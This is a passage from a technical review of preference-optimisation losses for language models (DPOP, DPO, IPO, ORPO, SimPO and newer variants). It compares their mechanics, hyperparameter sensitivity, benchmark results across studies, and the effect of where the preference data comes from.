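DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the policy only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference:

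$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta h - \beta \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to ORPO's $\lambda$. In the running pair, the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −22, so DPOP matches DPO until the policy's value falls below that. At −25 the shortfall is 3. With $\lambda$ = 5 and the rejected response at −50, the loss is 0.80, compared with 0.51 at the start, so the change that lowered DPO's loss raises DPOP's. Below the reference level, the penalty also multiplies the push on the chosen response by $1 + \lambda$, here 6.

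DPOP sets a floor under the chosen response's probability at the reference level but doesn't otherwise raise it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows this in a toy problem where DPO drove both probabilities to zero, while DPOP drove only the rejected one to zero and left the chosen one roughly where it started. DPO with an SFT term and BDPO, the paper's own method, both behaved as intended. DPOP's floor makes sense if the reference model already answers well, as in the refusal experiment, but is less helpful if that model rarely produces the chosen kind of answer.

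### Filtering the pairs

Another option is to keep DPO's loss and remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, *Unintentional Unalignment* kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using a length-normalised version of the score so that the filter wouldn't favour long chosen responses. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. Most of the discarded pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals.

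The filter discarded most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. A developer with a small dataset may not have enough pairs to filter this heavily, and general chat data may not need it. Another option is to use better pairs. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models made the chosen responses more likely and did not reduce refusals.

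### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 changes how the loss treats the rejected response and leaves the chosen response's term alone. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the gradient from a rejected response once that response is very improbable. *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge about the responses to weaken the downward push from the start. Both target the squeezing effect, but neither sets a lower bound on the chosen response's probability.

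*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* goes further. Its objective DIL-BCE replaces DPO's single gradient weight per pair with two:

$$d_w = \sigma(-\tilde z_w), \qquad d_l = \sigma(\tilde z_l)$$

where $\tilde z_w$ and $\tilde z_l$ are separate scores for the chosen and rejected responses. If both scores fall, the push on the chosen response strengthens and the push on the rejected one fades, so $d_w/d_l$ rises when the chosen response most needs it. With scores of −2 and −2, for example, the pushes are 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of about 7. DPO's ratio would still be 1. The gradients remain coupled through the shared parameters, and the paper notes that training may reach the desired behaviour only after an early stage.

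*ACPO* applies a similar asymmetry to models that handle images and text. It keeps the chosen response's reward steady and mostly changes the rejected response's reward. The chosen reward rose by about 8.5 and then stayed level, whereas under DPO it declined. This confirms that the loss has its intended effect, but a steady reward isn't itself evidence of better answers.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the RLHF objective from which DPO is derived. It replaces the KL divergence with other divergences and looks for those that still give a computable loss without driving the probabilities of both responses to zero. If this works in large models, the divergence penalty itself would prevent that collapse.

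## Experiments that compare the four objectives

The ranking of the four objectives changes with how widely researchers search for hyperparameters. In the SimPO paper's 2024 comparison, chat models trained with SimPO scored several points higher than those trained with the other objectives. In a 2026 study with wider hyperparameter searches, all four objectives scored almost the same.

### SimPO's lead in 2024

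Meng and colleagues compared the objectives in four setups. For Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat dialogues, then trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs, whose responses came from other models. For Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Instruct, they started from the developers' own chat models and sampled new responses from them. Within each setup, they used the same pairs and starting model for every objective, including ORPO, which did better from the fine-tuned model than from the pretrained one.

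*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* searched four learning rates for each method. It also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, four of $\tau$ for IPO, four of $\lambda$ for ORPO, and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
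|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's, and each trained model's score has a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads DPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base but by only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap. The methods score similarly on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO, ORPO and SimPO each scored 8.0 out of 10 on Llama-3-Instruct and IPO scored 8.3, compared with 8.1 for the starting model.

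The order is very different on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 58.2% |
| ORPO | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

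ORPO was the best of the four in three setups and improved on the starting model in two, which Meng and colleagues credit to its SFT term. IPO lost more than half of the starting model's accuracy on Llama-3-Base, despite its reference model and finite target. In that setup, all four stayed within a point of the starting model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. All four improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and SimPO gained the most, from 45.3% to 59.5%.

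Jang and colleagues later repeated the chat evaluations for three of these setups and for Llama-3-Instruct with better labels. Their length-controlled win rates for the four objectives are within about 3 points of the original ones, and SimPO again comes first in every setup. When they also adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for answer style, SimPO led DPO by 7.4 points on Mistral-Base but by only 0.3 to 1.7 points in the other three setups. SimPO's large lead on Arena-Hard therefore seems to be specific to weaker starting models.

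### A wider search

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to hold everything else equal when comparing the objectives. They gave every method a separate SFT stage, removed the SFT term from ORPO, and added a $\beta$ that multiplies ORPO's log-odds margin. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, in most cases with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

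ORPO did much better when it started from an SFT model and dropped its SFT term. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Ordinary one-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8%, and starting from the SFT model but keeping the SFT term gave 13.4%. In the main experiments, which used UltraChat for the SFT stage, tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

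The next table has the main results. The Llama columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The Qwen columns are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks after training on pairs of worked solutions.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, mean of best three settings | Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | Qwen 2.5 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0% | 10.3% | – | 22.2% | 24.0% |
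| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| ORPO, without SFT term | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the other methods, once tuned, perform about as well as DPO or worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPO, ORPO and SimPO score slightly higher than DPO, but by at most 1.4 points, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8. ORPO has the highest single score there but the lowest average over its three best settings, so its first place may be partly due to one lucky run.

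On the simpler task of summarising Reddit posts, all four objectives produced summaries that beat the dataset's own in 90% to 92% of comparisons. With 500 test posts and win rates this close to 100%, the experiment couldn't have detected a small difference between the objectives. SimPO is slightly behind on mathematics at both model sizes. At 14 billion parameters, about 70% of the gap between SimPO and DPO comes from one benchmark, MinervaMath, where SimPO scored 18.2% and DPO scored 23.7%.

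Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted chat quality against KL divergence from the starting model for Llama 3.1 8B. No objective was clearly better at a given divergence, since the confidence intervals overlap. However, SimPO and ORPO have no term that ties them to the reference model, and models trained with the odds-based losses remained some distance from it even at high $\beta$. DPO and IPO were also less likely to deteriorate when the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ was badly chosen. In these experiments, using a reference model made the results less sensitive to tuning but did not raise the best score.

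The amount of SFT data also affected the results. With 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 dialogues, every method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the hyperparameters they had tuned on the fully trained SFT model, so SimPO and ORPO might do better with 1% to 5% of the data if they were tuned for it.

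### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The largest gap in this study is between the four objectives and four pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses score each response separately, pushing the chosen one's score up and the rejected one's down. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pointwise losses had win rates of 20.8% to 23.2%, below all four objectives.

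ORPO and ASFT offer the most direct comparison because both use the same log-odds. ORPO's pairwise loss uses the difference between the log-odds of the chosen and rejected responses, while ASFT's pointwise loss treats them separately. ORPO reached 28.3% and ASFT 20.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test with the score from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on mathematics and the pointwise version 29.2%.

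Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that pointwise training uses part of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of both responses to a prompt together. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 4. With $\beta$ = 1, the pairwise logistic loss is $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.31. ASFT's pointwise loss is $-\log \sigma(5) - \log \sigma(-4)$, or 4.02, nearly all of it because the rejected response's score is above zero. Lowering both scores by 4.5 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.31 but reduces ASFT's to 0.95, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

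They predict that the disadvantage will appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones to even begin removing the shifts. To test this, they trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial pairs, adding a bonus to both responses for half of the prompts. All the losses ranked pairs equally well without the bonus. With the bonus, the pairwise losses did better at around three hidden units, and the gap closed as the networks grew.

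The toy experiment supports the mechanism, but it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are of "intermediate" difficulty for a language model. The gap was missing or small on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback and on summarisation. The paper classes the first task as too hard and the second as too easy. On Qwen, the gap was absent at 7 billion parameters and clear at 14 billion, but a larger model could just as easily have made the task too easy for a gap to appear.

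None of this helps a developer choose among the four objectives, because they all fall on the same side of the divide. In the toy experiment, DPO, SimPO and ORPO have the same loss, because the network outputs a score directly, which removes the differences in how they compute it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, so their results are almost directly comparable. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 21.5% in the first study and 23.1% in the second. IPO's rose from 11.8% to 24.5%, and DPO's and ORPO's rose from about 15% to between 22.5% and 24.5%. The SFT models scored 8.4% in the first study and 6.9% in the second, so an easier evaluation or a better starting point can't explain these gains. Most of SimPO's lead in this setup disappeared because the other three methods improved.

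For DPO and IPO, the most likely reason is the search ranges. Meng and colleagues tried no value below 0.01 for DPO's $\beta$ or IPO's $\tau$. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with $\beta$ at 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, and their best IPO results with $\tau$ at 0.001 on both models. The table shows how these values affect a pair whose reference-relative margin has reached 100, which is plausible for responses of several hundred tokens.

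| Setting | Gradient weight at a margin of 100, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.01% |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.01 | 54% |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.003 | 85% |
| IPO, $\tau$ = 0.01 (target 50) | −100% |
| IPO, $\tau$ = 0.001 (target 500) | 80% |

With $\tau$ = 0.01, IPO's gradient on this pair would be as large as it was at the start of training, but it would shrink the margin instead of widening it. With $\tau$ = 0.001, IPO behaves almost exactly like DPO with $\beta$ = 0.003. Both weights are nearly constant over the margins that most pairs probably reach in one epoch, and AdamW removes most of the remaining difference in scale. This would explain why the two methods tie. It also means IPO got its best chat scores with a setting where its distinguishing feature, the finite target, hardly matters.

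The best values of $\beta$ don't carry over to other tasks. On Qwen 2.5 7B with mathematics data, DPO did best at $\beta$ = 0.1, more than thirty times its best value on Llama 3.1 8B. IPO did best at $\beta$ = 0.05, which sets a target margin of only 10. SimPO's best $\beta$ rose from 1 to 20.

ORPO is a different case because the two studies didn't train the same loss. Meng and colleagues kept its SFT term and got 12.2% on Llama-3-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues got a similar 13.4% on Llama 3.1 8B with the term and 24.1% without it. Removing the term probably weakens mathematical ability, since the term is the most likely reason that ORPO preserved this ability in the earlier study, but the later study didn't measure GSM8K after chat training.

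Neither study tuned all four objectives equally. Meng and colleagues tried four times as many loss settings for SimPO as for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO more than SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran SimPO at a single learning rate with $\gamma/\beta$ fixed at 0.5, but ran DPO at three learning rates for each of its six values of $\beta$. They searched over $\gamma$ on Mistral, where SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.3% compared with 15.9% for IPO. So even with wide tuning, which objective ranks first can depend on the benchmark.

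The later study started only from pretrained models, so it also doesn't contradict SimPO's lead on Instruct models. In Meng and colleagues' later experiments with Gemma 2 9B, another developer-tuned chat model, SimPO scored 72.4% and DPO 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but their Arena-Hard scores were nearly the same, at 59.1% and 58.9%. They submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma model. They didn't submit the DPO model, so the votes don't show which objective is better.

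### Length, judges and chance

Part of SimPO's advantage depends on whether a benchmark adjusts for answer length. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 47.5%. After the adjustment for length, SimPO had 53.7% and DPO 48.2%, because SimPO's answers were 11% shorter. SimPO's entire lead in that setup therefore comes from giving similarly appealing answers in fewer words. Some developers will value that, but it doesn't show that the answers are otherwise better.

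On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, and adjusting for length reduces its lead in win rate from 8.3 points to 6.4. Jang and colleagues' length-controlled Arena-Hard scores, 14.9% for SimPO and 8.7% for DPO, also show that length alone doesn't account for the result.

Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, uses Llama 3.3 70B instead of a GPT model as the AlpacaEval judge in its ablations, and warns that results can be compared only within each table. Viano and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare their rating-based methods with DPO, IPO and SimPO. They left most methods at $\beta$ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6, but tuned their own methods' extra parameters on one of the models. The best $\beta$ can be far from 0.1, so their experiment is weak evidence of how DPO, IPO and SimPO rank against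 each other.

The published error bars usually cover the choice of test questions or the sampling of answers, but not the variation between training runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that DPO's accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across random seeds. If that figure applied to chat win rates, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The differences among the four objectives on Llama 3.1 8B would then be far too small to interpret, and even a lead of 4 or 5 points would need repeated runs to confirm.

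Picking the best of many runs adds a further bias, since a method with more settings has more chances of a lucky score. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, DPO needed three runs of 2 hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, for a total of 6 hours. SimPO's runs were shorter, at 1.5 hours each, but its search over two parameters needed eighteen of them, for a total of 27 hours.

### Model size and task

The 2026 study of seed variation also found that the ranking depends on model size. At 3 billion parameters, SimPO scored 6.9% accuracy, below the untrained baseline, while DPO scored 14.4% and plain SFT 18.4%. At 7 billion the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4% and SFT at 76.4%. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA gave nearly the same results as full training, so it doesn't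 explain the reversal.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* attributes the change to scale, but DPO's 68-point rise between neighbouring model sizes is hard to explain by scale alone. Some of the rise could reflect a threshold, such as whether the model reliably answers in the format the grader expects. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw no such reversal between their 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where SimPO stayed within 1.5 points of the other three objectives at both sizes.

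The objectives perform similarly at 14 billion parameters, the largest size in any of these comparisons that includes SimPO. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the four differ by 1.3 points in average mathematics accuracy. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found almost no difference between SimPO and the two forms of DPO at their best settings on Phi-3 Medium, which also has 14 billion parameters. A reward model scored the answers in that experiment, rather than a GPT judge.

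The SimPO paper reports drops in GSM8K accuracy after training on chat pairs, but the same objectives can improve it considerably when the pairs are about mathematics. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs of worked solutions, GSM8K accuracy rose from 66.8% after SFT to 83.0% with DPO, 82.4% with IPO, 83.0% with ORPO and 78.9% with SimPO. For a developer who cares about mathematics, adding such pairs looks like a better remedy than changing the objective.

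### Where the responses come from

Better preference data can raise win rates more than a better loss function. When Meng and colleagues used a different reward model to label the Llama-3-Instruct pairs, the length-controlled win rate rose by 7.9 points for DPO, 11.2 for IPO, 9.6 for ORPO and 9.0 for SimPO. Each of these gains is larger than SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO on the original labels. With the new labels, IPO matched SimPO on Arena-Hard, at 36.6% and 36.5%. Meng and colleagues observe that a strong starting model and good preference data make the algorithms harder to tell apart.

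Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if another model did. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) checked 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model it tested tended to give its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's. Training on off-policy pairs therefore compares two responses that the model would rarely write.

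The evidence on which source works better depends on the starting model and the task:

- *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base with DPO on its own responses and on those of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's responses gave clearly better results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already good chat models, the models' own responses worked better.
- *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) held the algorithm fixed at DPO and varied only the source. On-policy data helped mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.
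- *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, used DPO on the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM. With responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, gains over the baseline were at most 1.7 points and often near zero. EuroLLM's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

*CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters rather than its quality. That seems too strong, since a 3-billion-parameter model may have written worse examples for a 9-billion-parameter one. *InCo-DPO* found the opposite for Mistral-Base when the outside model was much better. A reasonable reading of both papers is that a model learns most easily from responses like its own, but a weak model gains more from examples it couldn't have produced.

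All of these data experiments used DPO, so they don't show whether a different source of responses would work better with another objective, though the formulas suggest that it might. Suppose the chosen response comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy itself, and the policy gives them average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.6 per token. DPO starts this pair, like every other, at a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. SimPO starts it at a margin of −0.6, which with $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1 gives a weight of 0.90. ORPO's preference term starts with a weight of 0.74. SimPO and ORPO would therefore give the most weight to pairs where the chosen text is least like the policy's own writing, which could do damage unless the other model is better.

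Of the SimPO paper's four setups, the Base ones used off-policy responses and the Instruct ones used on-policy responses. SimPO led in both, so the source of the responses alone doesn't explain its lead. But the starting models also differed between Base and Instruct, so we can't tell how much the source contributed.

### What open recipes use

Open post-training recipes from the past two years mostly use DPO, often length-normalised. *Tulu 3* gives the most direct reason, reporting that only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model in an early comparison. It also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm, on UltraFeedback. Two PPO settings averaged 54.5 and 55.5, below the 57.3 of the best length-normalised DPO run.

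Later projects largely adopted the loss from *Tulu 3*. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from the same institute as *Tulu 3*, and *When Data is the Algorithm* cites *Tulu 3*'s recommendation as its reason for using the loss on six further models, including versions of Apertus, SmolLM and Instella. The number of models trained with the loss is therefore weaker evidence for it than it seems, because several of them used it on the basis of that one comparison, in which SimPO had only two runs.

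The compute required gives developers another reason to avoid a large search. *Tulu 3*'s final DPO stage took 10 hours on 8 H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model (about 80 GPU-hours) and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model (about 1,200 GPU-hours). Trying the SimPO paper's twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the larger model would take around 12,000 GPU-hours, even if each run were 20% faster than DPO. A developer could tune on a small model instead, but the best settings above varied considerably between models and tasks.

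For long tasks, the main alternative to DPO is online reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to avoid the cost of online training for a research agent that searches for information over many steps. Its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times and scored the attempts. They paired each of the best two attempts with each of the worst two, giving four pairs per task, and kept only pairs whose scores differed, which left about 21,000. The data are on-policy at the start of training but stay fixed afterwards.

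*Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its alignment ablations compare offline DPO, length-normalised DPO and online DPO, which generates new pairs during training, as well as ways of combining the offline and online versions. The developers varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the batch size for each. These sweeps do not include IPO, ORPO or SimPO.
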